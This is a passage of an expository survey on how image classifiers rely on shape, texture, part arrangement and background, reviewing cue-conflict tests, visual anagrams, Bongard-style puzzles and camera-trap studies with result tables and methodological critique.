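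Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and stated that there was no right or wrong answer. Of people's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

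One could object that "elephant" isn't a mistake here, since no real animal has a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. It counts as a category error only because people almost always name such images by their shape. Two simpler tests by the same team avoid this problem by using black silhouettes and line drawings of edges, for which only one label makes sense. The CNNs did much worse than people on both. But those images look very different from the photographs the networks were trained on, which might be enough to explain the failure. Geirhos and colleagues designed the conflict images partly to avoid this mismatch.

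### Calculating shape bias

Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found that a ResNet-50 named the shape on 11.7% of conflict images and the texture on 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. The calculation leaves out the remaining 39.9% of answers, which matched neither.

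Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to measuring shape bias as the share of shape answers among all answers that name either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names them on 80% and 20%. Shape bias can also rise only because the network has become worse at recognising textures.

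They also found that many of the conflict images are hard to recognise. They asked 88 people to identify the shape in some images and the texture in others, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. When CNNs trained on ImageNet could answer with any of its 1,000 categories, they named the shape on an average of 4% of images and the texture on 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. Geirhos and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

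The finding that older CNNs favor texture over shape is fairly secure, but small differences in shape bias between two models mean little without their separate shape and texture scores.

### Changing the training images

If texture is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, training does little to make a network use anything else. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by repainting every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer predicts the category, but objects mostly keep their outlines. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on photographs.

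The stylised training reduced top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on photographs raised it to 76.7%, slightly above the original. The network trained only on stylised images was also more resistant to almost every kind of distortion except blur. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this to its use of shape, but later evidence makes that doubtful. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 classifiers and found that those with a higher shape bias were not necessarily more resistant to distortion.

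Hermann and colleagues raised shape bias with milder changes. Standard training uses random crops that can cover as little as 8% of a photograph, so a crop may contain a cat's fur but none of its outline. Replacing these with centre crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. In a separate series of experiments, they combined larger random crops with colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training, and reached 62.2%. Shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of images while texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%, so this network did get better at naming shapes. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

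Changing the architecture had much less effect. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 23.2%, and a version with local attention in place of every convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%. Hermann and colleagues also trained CNNs on figures devised by the psychologist David Navon, in which many copies of a small letter form a large one. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. On this evidence, the training data matter more than the architecture, at least for networks of this size.

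### Larger models

Shape bias later rose well above the level of these early CNNs. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for the vision transformer ViT-22B, while most earlier models were at 20 to 30%. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) compares ViT-22B with several other systems.

| System | Type | Shape bias |
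|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | CNN | 21% |
| ViT-L, trained on a larger version of ImageNet | Vision transformer | 42% |
| CLIP, 80 phrasings of each category name | Image-text model | 57% |
| CLIP, one phrasing | Image-text model | 80% |
| ViT-22B, trained on 4 billion images | Vision transformer | 87% |
| Parti | Image generator | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion | Image generator | 93% |
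| Imagen | Image generator | 99% |
| People | | 96% |

The two CLIP rows differ only in the captions the user compares with the image. Changing the wording moved the shape bias by 23 points, so the score depends partly on the captions and not just on what the image encoder has learned. The version with the lower shape bias was more accurate on a set of 17 difficult tests, at 71% against 55%.

Jaini and colleagues turned three text-to-image models, Parti, Stable Diffusion and Imagen, into classifiers. For Imagen and Stable Diffusion, they added noise to the test image and had the model reconstruct it once for each category, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". The model's answer was the category whose reconstruction came closest to the original. Of the models tested, Imagen had the highest error consistency with people, meaning that its mistakes most often fell on the same images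 as theirs.

Some of this may come from the noise, which hides fine texture more than outlines. Jaini and colleagues suspected this because the reconstructions usually lacked texture. When they trained a ResNet-50 on images with the same kind of noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%. Adding noise to the test images as well raised it to 78%, but lowered accuracy on the 17 tests from 57% to 43%. A classifier can therefore score high on shape bias because its input has lost texture. This explanation doesn't apply to Parti, which generates images by a different method and classifies them without added noise.

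Neither a model's size nor its accuracy reliably predicts its shape bias. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) reports that more accurate models generally have a higher shape bias, with large differences between families of architecture. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on the conflict images when they held the architecture fixed at ResNet-50 and varied only the training method. Among multimodal language models, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found no relation between shape bias and the size of the language model. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model from 2023, had one of the lowest shape biases in the study. We can't infer much about the multimodal systems of 2026 from models this old, but the result does show that later systems don't always follow shape more than their predecessors did.

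### Shape information in the late layers

A network that labels the image "elephant" might have lost the cat's outline early on, or it might still represent the outline but give it little weight. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on the late layers of two CNNs to classify the shape or the texture in conflict images. Random guessing among the 16 categories would be right 6.25% of the time.

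| Network | Probe names the texture | Probe names the shape | Network's own answer names the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 65.6% | 77.9% | 19.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 66.2% | 16.3% |

The probes had an advantage because they were trained on conflict images and the networks were not, but the gap is still large. The probes' accuracy on shape also fell late in both networks, in AlexNet's final layers and at the step where ResNet-50 averages each filter's responses over the whole image, which discards their positions. Much of the fault therefore seems to lie near the readout.

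Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how much of each layer encodes shape and how much encodes texture. They compared pairs of images that shared only a shape with pairs that shared only a texture. A neuron, their term for one number in the representation, counts towards shape if it takes similar values for both images in the same-shape pairs. In the last of ResNet-50's five stages, which has 2,048 neurons, they estimated 349 for shape and 692 for texture. After training on stylised images, the estimates were 536 and 477, with nearly all of the change in the last two stages. These figures are shares calculated from correlations, so they don't identify which particular neurons encode shape or texture.

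The network that gained accuracy had barely changed, with 376 for shape and 640 for texture. Geirhos and colleagues had trained it on both sets and then fine-tuned it on photographs.

Islam and colleagues then tested whether an object's outline could be recovered from a frozen ResNet-50. They trained a small readout to mark the pixels belonging to an object and scored the overlap with the true area. The score was 79.8%, close to the 82.2% they got by retraining the whole network, and well above the 58.0% from an untrained one. With a simpler readout, they compared the stages:

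| Stage of ResNet-50 | Marks the object | Marks the object and names its category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.7% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 52.7% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 59.6% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 33.9% |
| 5 | 70.6% | 50.9% |

The outline is already available at stage 4, but it is only weakly connected to a category there. On images whose textures had been replaced, this connection almost disappeared even at the last stage. A larger readout still scored 45.7% at marking objects, but 8.5% at both marking and naming them. So the network represents that something with an outline is there, but doesn't represent that it is a cat in a way the readout can use.

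Like any probe, this one doesn't show what the network's own answers depend on. Islam and colleagues came closer by keeping only the neurons most specific to shape or to texture. The texture neurons gave better results in the ImageNet-trained network, and the shape neurons did in the one trained on stylised images. But they trained new readouts for this test too, so the original readout's use of shape remains untested.

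### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the conflict images cannot show what a network relies on, and they object to three parts of Geirhos and colleagues' test. The transferred textures also carry colour and pieces of outline, so a network that seems to answer by texture may be using one of those instead. The texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives the network much more of it to use. Participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

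Burgert and colleagues also distinguish preference from reliance. A network might follow texture when shape and texture disagree, yet depend mainly on shape in ordinary photographs, where the cues agree. To measure reliance, they removed one cue at a time and calculated retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. A network that classifies 90% of the originals and 45% of the altered images correctly has a retained accuracy of 50%.

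The researchers disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A 3-by-3 grid was meant to break up the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid was meant to break up the shapes of the parts as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by turning the image grey. Twenty people took the same test as the networks, this time with written category names instead of icons.

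| Percentage of accuracy retained | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, older training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The older ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when local shape was removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept 62% without local shape, and CLIP came within a point of people. But EfficientNet, another CNN with a modern recipe, kept only 24%.

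Comparing the 80% with the 28% is fair only if the two alterations are about equally severe, and they don't seem to be. By Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, the filter leaves about half of the texture signal, while the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape signal. A network that relied equally on shape and texture would probably lose more from the shuffle.

Heinert and colleagues used much heavier smoothing and got the reverse result. They also shuffled the images differently, filling 32 irregular cells with random pieces of the same image. ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, classified 98.9% of the original images correctly, 84.8% of the shuffled ones and only 32.6% of the smoothed ones. ConvNeXt-L, a large modern CNN, scored 99.6%, 96.9% and 83.8%. The cue an older CNN appears to rely on therefore depends a great deal on how severely the experimenter degrades each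 one.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the alterations equally severe. They described each image by a fixed set of measurements of its detail at different scales and positions, without using a neural network. From these they calculated the ratio of the distance between the 16 categories to the spread within each category. They defined damage as the proportion by which an alteration reduces this ratio, so a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 is damage of 0.25. They then compared blurring the image with warping it along a grid, at settings that did the same damage. All five CNNs they tested lost more of their accuracy under blur, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

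This is better controlled than comparing arbitrary settings, but Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations, so their result is not a clean reversal of Burgert and colleagues'. They replaced shuffling with warping, and the edge-preserving filter with a plain blur that also damages outlines. In a pilot test at one setting of each, before any matching, four of the five CNNs already lost more from blur than from warping. The choice of alteration may therefore account for much of the difference. The measure of damage is also open to question because it was fitted to only 800 images, each described by up to 512 numbers, and may partly reflect accidental features of those images.

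Kim and colleagues instead built test images that show the cues separately. Ten of their categories are recognisable mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. A network gets 1 point if the right category is its first answer, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if third, and so on. They average the points for each cue, then divide the texture average by the sum of the two averages to get texture's share. ResNet-50's share was 0.49, so it had no clear preference, whereas the old conflict images gave 0.77. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of models trained on much larger collections, leaned towards shape.

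These images are much easier to recognise, but they don't test which cue a network would follow if shape and texture suggested different classes for the same object. Good scores on hourglasses and coral show only that it can use both cues. Identifying brain coral by its texture is also not an error, since texture is much of what makes it look like brain coral. Texture is a surface cue in the sense used here only when it overrides what a person would go by.

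### Whether convolution is the cause

Hermann and colleagues concluded that texture bias comes mainly from ImageNet and the usual training methods, which implies that better data should remove it. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, instead attributes the bias to the architecture. Convolutional filters cover only a small area, and pooling discards the exact positions that make up an overall shape. Kayyam argues that more data can change how a CNN behaves on a given test but leaves this mechanism in place, so the bias will return when the images change.

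Kayyam's experiment uses images of 28 by 28 pixels, each containing either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, in varying positions and sizes. Networks trained on 5,000 images can solve the task by shape or by texture, since the two always go together. The test then swaps the textures. Every network did almost perfectly on the original pairing, but accuracy collapsed after the swap because the answers followed the texture. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The texture covered only the object, which meets one of Burgert and colleagues' objections.

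In one variant, Kayyam forced most of a CNN's internal responses to zero, which made it rely more on shape without any change to the data. This shows architecture can matter, but the gain disappeared on textured versions of two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the larger claim. Kayyam reports that texture alone consistently beat shape alone across the comparison, which included a multilayer perceptron (a simple network with no convolution or pooling) and a small vision transformer. If that holds for the perceptron, convolution cannot be the whole explanation. Another possibility is that stripes and dots are easier to tell apart at this size than a small square and a small circle. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* supports this. In experiments with artificial images,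 CNNs favoured whichever cue had the stronger signal and less noise, whether texture, shape or colour.

Findings from 5,000 tiny images and ten passes through the data also may not generalize to models trained on billions of photographs. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% with no change of architecture, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that data cannot fix the bias, unless one accepts Kayyam's view that such changes are superficial. ViT-22B's 87% doesn't refute the narrower claim about CNNs, because ViT-22B is a transformer. Some large CNNs do still follow texture. Heinert and colleagues measured a shape bias of 34.8% for ConvNeXt-L on the conflict images and 45.6% for RegNetY, another large CNN, although both were nearly perfect on ordinary photographs of the same categories. Both networks were trained on ImageNet, so either their architecture or their training data could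 explain the result.

Kayyam and Burgert agree more than their titles suggest. In *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Kayyam argues that apparent shape bias usually comes from local fragments of outline rather than the structure of the whole object. Burgert and colleagues also found that the older ResNet-50 depends on local detail. It kept 83% of its accuracy when large squares of the image were shuffled, but only 28% when smaller ones were. Whether that detail counts as "texture" or "local shape" is partly a matter of definition. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy after the coarser shuffle, so that test is too easy to show whether people or models use overall shape. Tests that rearrange an object's parts, such as the configural shape score, address this more directly.

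### What could settle the dispute

Almost no one disputes that older CNNs trained on ImageNet usually classify the conflict images by texture. Researchers still disagree about how much these networks depend on texture in ordinary photographs, and whether convolution or the training data is responsible.

Answering the second question requires an experiment that varies architecture and data separately. One could train a CNN and a vision transformer of similar size on ImageNet, then train fresh copies of both on the same collection of several billion images, with identical cropping and augmentation. The test images should have texture only on the object, and people should first confirm that shape and texture are equally easy to recognise alone. If Kayyam is right, the CNN will keep relying on texture after the larger run, while the transformer will shift towards shape. If Hermann and colleagues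 are right, both will shift by about the same amount. Their comparison of attention with convolution is the closest experiment so far, but it used only ImageNet.

For ordinary photographs, human accuracy would be a better standard than the handmade measurements of Jiang and colleagues. Experimenters could adjust how much shape or texture they remove until people lose, say, 10% of their accuracy in each case, then give the same images to the networks. A CNN that lost 10% when shape was removed and 40% when texture was removed would depend on texture more than people do. Repeating the test with several ways of removing each cue would help, because a result found only with blur may reflect how the network handles blur rather than how much it relies on shape or texture.

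## Objects that differ only in how their parts are arranged

A classifier can respond to shape without using the shape of the whole object. A trunk, a large ear and a thick leg each have a recognisable outline, and a network that detects all three could label an image "elephant" wherever they appear in it. Testing a classifier on a cat with elephant skin doesn't rule this out, because a pair of pointed ears may be enough for the label "cat". A better test keeps the parts and changes only their arrangement.

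### High accuracy without any arrangement

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed how accurate a classifier can be without information about arrangement. They altered ResNet-50 so that each position in its last layer depended on a patch of the image at most 33 pixels wide. The resulting network, BagNet, scores every patch separately for each of the 1,000 categories, averages the scores over the image and applies softmax. Because the scores are averaged, the positions of the patches don't affect the result. BagNet still ranked the correct category in its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's.

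Because BagNet only averages patch scores, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches produced an answer. For the tench, a large fish, the evidence was often fingers against a greenish background, since people in these photographs tend to hold the fish up. Both BagNet and VGG-16, an ordinary CNN, labelled a photograph of a cleaver "granny smith", and BagNet's evidence was the apple-like edges of some sliced cucumber.

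Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary CNNs ignore where an image's parts are, as BagNet must by design. They scrambled images with an algorithm that preserves the overall statistics of VGG-16's responses but not their positions. People found the scrambled images much harder to recognize, while VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Brendel and Bethge also masked patches one at a time and then together. In BagNet, masking several distant patches together lowers a score by exactly the sum of the separate losses. VGG-16 came close to this for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks departed from it further. "Bag of features" therefore described some CNNs of the time much better than others.

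*Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape* (Baker, 2022) reports data on animal silhouettes that were whole, fragmented or "Frankenstein". Nicholas Baker and James Elder made the Frankensteins by cutting each silhouette across the middle, flipping the bottom half and rejoining the halves. People recognised fewer Frankensteins than whole animals, whereas the networks did about equally well on both. York University, where Elder works, announced the result as evidence that these networks lack people's configural shape perception, the ability to perceive how parts fit together. The method is limited because flipping half of a symmetric shape changes nothing, and a silhouette leaves out everything inside the outline.

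### Sixteen pieces that make a wolf or an elephant

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) presents pairs of images in which both images are made from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

Doshi and colleagues made the pairs with an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. At each step, the generator made one prediction for the current image, steered towards a wolf, and another for the same image with its 16 squares rearranged, steered towards an elephant. The researchers put the second prediction back into the original order and added it to the first, so the same squares had to form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The prompts asked for simple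 black paint on a grey background so that the texture would fit any of the nine animals in the test.

A network earns credit only if it names both images of a pair correctly. Suppose a classifier merely counts pieces. It receives the same pieces twice and gives the same answer twice, perhaps "wolf". Marked image by image, it would score 50% without using arrangement at all, but marked by pairs, it scores zero. The configural shape score (CSS) of a classifier f is

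CSS = (1/N) × Σ [f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(x′ᵢ) = y′ᵢ]

where N is the number of pairs, xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the two images of pair i, and yᵢ and y′ᵢ are the animals they show. The bracket counts as 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Guessing separately among nine animals gives 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or 1.2%, which is less than one pair in the original set of 72.

| Network | What it learned from | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Pairs right, of 72 | CSS |
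|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ImageNet labels | 61.28% | 4 | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 76.35% | 17 | 23.61% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84.1% | 44 | 61.11% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 74.96% | 56 | 77.78% |

The supervised ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP ViT-B/16 have the same general transformer design, and their ImageNet accuracies differ by less than 1.5 percentage points, but SigLIP named more than three times as many pairs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to whether a classifier uses the arrangement of parts. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because SigLIP was trained with captions and on far more images, and it used category prompts instead of a readout trained on ImageNet.

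When the pieces move, new edges form along the seams, and a network might recognise the animal from those. BagNet's result counts against this, because a 33-pixel patch can straddle a seam and BagNet still got only four pairs right. Doshi and colleagues also cropped the images from 256 to 224 pixels before testing, which trims different parts of the pieces in each arrangement, so the two images that a network receives don't have exactly the same content. BagNet's low score suggests that this flaw is harmless too.

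People saw each image for 750 milliseconds, followed by visual noise. The best of the 86 networks, mostly DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP (another image-text model), came close to their score. A larger set of 1,440 pairs gave nearly the same scores (a correlation of 0.99), but the test covers only nine animals in a single painted style. The style probably doesn't explain the weaker networks' low scores, since they could often name one image of a pair.

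### Why a higher shape bias barely helped

Doshi and colleagues tested three methods of raising shape bias: training on stylised images, adversarial training (training on images altered to cause mistakes), and keeping only the strongest responses in each layer. All three raised it substantially, but the configural shape score (CSS) rose modestly or not at all.

A network can move towards the shape answer on a conflict image by becoming worse at recognising texture, or by responding to a fragment of outline such as an ear. Neither change helps with the anagrams, because both images contain the same textures and nearly all of the same fragments. Training on stylised images leaves those fragments in place. When Doshi and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced a ResNet-50 trained this way, they found small, texture-rich areas rather than whole objects.

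They also removed the conflicting texture from the background of the conflict images, leaving it only on the object. Without any retraining, this raised shape bias in ordinary networks about as much as stylised training had. Across the 86 networks, shape bias and CSS had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. This supports Kayyam's suspicion that apparent shape bias often comes from local outline, at least for the CNNs these methods produced. That explanation fits SigLIP and DINOv2 less well.

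### Where the arrangement enters the computation

In a vision transformer, information passes from one patch to another only through attention, so an experimenter can block it between nearby patches or between distant ones. Doshi and colleagues did this with DINOv2-B/14, which divides an image into 256 patches. In one layer at a time, they let each patch attend only to patches within one or two steps of it, or only to patches further away. The CLS token could still attend to everything.

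Restricting attention to near patches in the middle layers sharply lowered CSS and changed the final CLS token. The same restriction in early or late layers had much less effect, and restricting attention to far patches had little effect in any layer. The near-only restriction lowered CSS less in the supervised ViT-B/16, but that model had only 17 pairs right to begin with, so its score had less room to fall. A further test on four sizes of DINOv2 blocked long-range attention in every layer before or after a chosen point. The final CLS token again changed most when the blocked layers included the middle ones.

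These restrictions are a form of ablation, so they provide causal evidence that DINOv2's answers on the anagrams depend on information passed between patches in the middle layers. It is less clear that distance is the reason. A patch has at most 13 patches within two steps, counting itself, so the near-only rule cuts off about 95% of its sources and the far-only rule about 5%. A fairer control would let each patch attend to 13 patches scattered across the image. If that did as much damage as the near-only rule, the number of sources would matter more than their distance. The same loss of sources has only a weak effect in early and late layers, so it isn't harmful everywhere.

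CNNs have no attention to block, so Doshi and colleagues compared representations instead. They used 60 image pairs of each of three kinds: the same pieces showing different animals, different pieces showing different animals, and different pieces showing the same animal. In the early layers of a large EVA-CLIP model, images with the same pieces had the most similar representations. Just past the midpoint, representations of the same animal began to grow more alike, and by the last layers sharing pieces made no difference. This change did not occur in ResNet-50, which got 12 of the 72 pairs right. In its final layers, the representations of a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces were still more alike than those of two wolves made of different pieces.

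This fault arises earlier in the network than the one the texture probes revealed near the readout. ResNet-50's last representation is still organised mainly by pieces, so new readout weights would have less information about their arrangement to use. However, the comparison is only correlational and measures overall similarity between images, so a readout might still be able to identify the animal from a small part of the representation. Training a probe on some anagram pairs and testing it on others would help to check this.

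### Training method, data or architecture

Doshi and colleagues credit the training objective. DINOv2 is trained to make its output for a small crop match a second network's output for most of the image, which rewards it for relating a part to the whole. Training with captions may have a similar effect, because a caption describes the full scene even when the crop doesn't show it. This explanation is plausible, but the study compared already trained networks that also differed in the amount and kind of training data.

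Architecture also affects the score. The standard ViT-B/16, which adds a learned code to each patch for its place in the grid, scored 23.61%. Versions with rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend on where two patches lie relative to each other, scored 51.38%. These were also supervised networks, so a large gain doesn't require captions or self-supervision.

Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026), in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, provide evidence that training data affects how closely networks match human perception. People had picked the odd one out among quadrilaterals, from squares to irregular figures, which gave a measure of how different each pair of shapes looks to them. The researchers compared this measure with distances between the networks' representations. The best networks reached a correlation of nearly 0.9, while a model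 that only listed properties such as right angles and parallel sides reached 0.68. Every network trained on two billion captioned images scored higher than the property model, and every network trained on standard ImageNet scored lower.

Pajot and colleagues predicted these correlations from the properties of each network. The size of the training set mattered far more than architecture, and the training method had no measurable effect. This is a problem for the explanation based on training objective, but the test used quadrilaterals, which differ in their sides and angles rather than in how their parts are arranged. The comparison also favored the networks, because Pajot and colleagues used whichever layer agreed best with people. In transformers trained on images and text, that was a middle layer, so the representation that reaches the readout was not the most human-like.

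In the same study, even the strong encoders fell short of people at matching photographs with simple geometric drawings, such as a fish made of an ellipse and a triangle. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports that the largest DINOv2 model was half as accurate as people on a test of three-dimensional shape. Networks trained on several views of the same scene came close to human accuracy. A network may therefore represent how a wolf's parts fit together in a picture and still do badly when the viewpoint changes.

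### "Same" and "different"

Arrangement also matters between objects. Whether two shapes are the same doesn't depend on what either shape is, so no single feature of the image determines the answer. Kim and co-workers' nine CNNs scored at or near chance on such problems. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) found that pretrained vision transformers can do much better after further training on images of coloured shapes. The easier of their two tasks was to decide whether two objects matched in both colour and shape. The harder was to decide whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, which they do if both pairs match or if neither does. Children under six struggle with the harder task. Versions of CLIP and DINOv2 scored at least 97% on both.

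CLIP compared objects in two stages, which Lepori and colleagues call perceptual and relational. In the first few layers, the patches of an object attended mostly to other patches of the same object, most strongly at layer 3. Around layers 5 and 6, attention shifted to the other object in the comparison, and in the harder task it then moved to the other pair.

They used interventions to find out what each stage contributes. In the early layers, they replaced the colour information in an object's representation with colour information from another image, leaving its shape unchanged, and the network's answer correctly changed from "different" to "same". This no longer worked from layer 5 onwards. For the harder task, they trained a probe to read whether a pair was "same" or "different", and it did well from layer 5 to the end. But adding the probe's "different" direction to the representation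 of a matching pair reliably changed the network's judgement only at layer 5. In the later layers, the information was still readable but no longer controlled the answer, much as in Huang and Chang's counting network.

The relation was only partly abstract. The network could still compare representations that Lepori and colleagues made by adding together the representations of real objects, but it failed to compare random ones.

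To see how each stage can fail, they trained transformers from scratch with only a few colours per shape. One extra training signal rewarded the network for keeping shape and colour in separate parts of its representation, and another rewarded it for attending first within objects and then between them. The table gives accuracy on new images, where guessing would give 50%.

| Extra training signal | Two objects | Two pairs |
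|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 50.1% |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 54.4% |
| Attention in stages | 93.9% | 50.1% |
| Both | – | 94.1% |

Either signal was enough for the easier task, but the harder one required both. This is good evidence that the signals caused the difference in performance, since the networks differed only in the added signals. Even with both, accuracy on the harder task fell to 77.4% for combinations of shape and colour that the network hadn't seen.

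A model's encoder may also capture a relation that its answer doesn't reflect. *Readout Blindness* (2026) reports that the frozen encoders of image-text models retain information about spatial direction, but the models' scores don't reflect it.

### Finding the relation without being told

Lepori and colleagues trained their networks on a relation they had chosen, but the solver of a Bongard problem has to work out the relation from the images. Mikhail Bongard published these puzzles in 1970. Each has six images on the left and six on the right, and a rule separates the two sides. For example, the arrows on one side might point in different directions, while those on the other all point the same way.

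*Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) presents 5,400 versions of Bongard problems with realistic generated pictures. The best of four multimodal models, InternVL2.5, chose the right rule 91% of the time from two options and 57% of the time from sixteen. With sixteen options, it scored around 75% on shape and size but below 50% on contour, rotation and angle. All four models were at chance, between 48% and 50%, when they had to put a new image on the correct side. Choosing a rule from a list is easier partly because a model can discard options that fit none of the pictures. When one model first described every image in words and another sorted the descriptions, accuracy rose to 58% at best, so some of the difficulty lies in comparing many images at once.

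Those four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones have done better on other versions of the puzzles. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) gave 99 of the original drawings to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. It stated a correct rule for 44, while people averaged 47. The total rose to 51 when it also wrote small programs to check its candidate rules. It failed on a triangle on the concave side of an arc, although models had handled triangles and concave shapes separately.

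Solutions to the original puzzles have been in print for decades, so Claude may have learned some of them. Langenfeld and colleagues tested for memorisation by swapping the two sides of the puzzles, which barely changed accuracy. But in that test they gave the model the rule and it only had to sort images, so the result doesn't show whether it had memorised the rules.

New puzzles avoid that problem. *RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) used a program to generate 108,797 of them and tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol on a portion. On rules that combine two conditions, the model picked the right rule from a list 84.09% of the time but stated it correctly in its own words only 5.31% of the time. When Xu and colleagues gave it such a rule and asked for a program to draw examples, 83.40% of the resulting scenes were correct. GPT-6-Sol can evidently use these rules when given them, but has difficulty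 working them out from pictures.

The 5.31% is uncertain because a small language model marked the explanations. Xu and colleagues report that it agreed with human markers 94% of the time, but if only one explanation in twenty is right, a marker that rejected every one would agree with them 95% of the time. In another of their experiments, a program checked drawn scenes instead. A model they had trained on the puzzles drew 50.09% of scenes correctly when given the true two-part rule, but only 21.20% when working from its own description of the pictures.

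## Animals in unusual places, and reliance on the background

An object's surroundings can also cause a classifier to mislabel it. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. For cows in a pasture, its top labels were "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with 99% confidence. For cows by the sea, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The labels for another seaside photograph included "mammal" but not "cow".

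Because a few photographs are weak evidence, Beery and colleagues also ran a controlled test with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. Each camera's background hardly changes between pictures. They used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, trained a CNN on images from ten sites, and tested it on images taken on other days at those sites and at nine new ones. It misclassified 19.1% of the animals at familiar sites and 41.0% at new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar.

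A classifier trained and tested on crops around each animal had error rates of 8.1% at familiar sites and 19.6% at new ones. Cropping therefore halved the gap in percentage points, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites. A crop keeps some of the ground and plants around the animal, and the sites also differed in lighting and camera type, so the background may not explain the whole gap.

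### Why training favours the grass

Suppose a training set has 1,000 images of cows, 950 on grass and 50 on sand, and 1,000 images of horses, 950 on sand and 50 on grass. Some of the animals are distant or half hidden, so judging by shape is right only 90% of the time.

| Photographs | Number | Right if judged by the ground | Right if judged by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 950 | 950 | 855 |
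| Cow on sand | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Horse on sand | 950 | 950 | 855 |
| Horse on grass | 50 | 0 | 45 |
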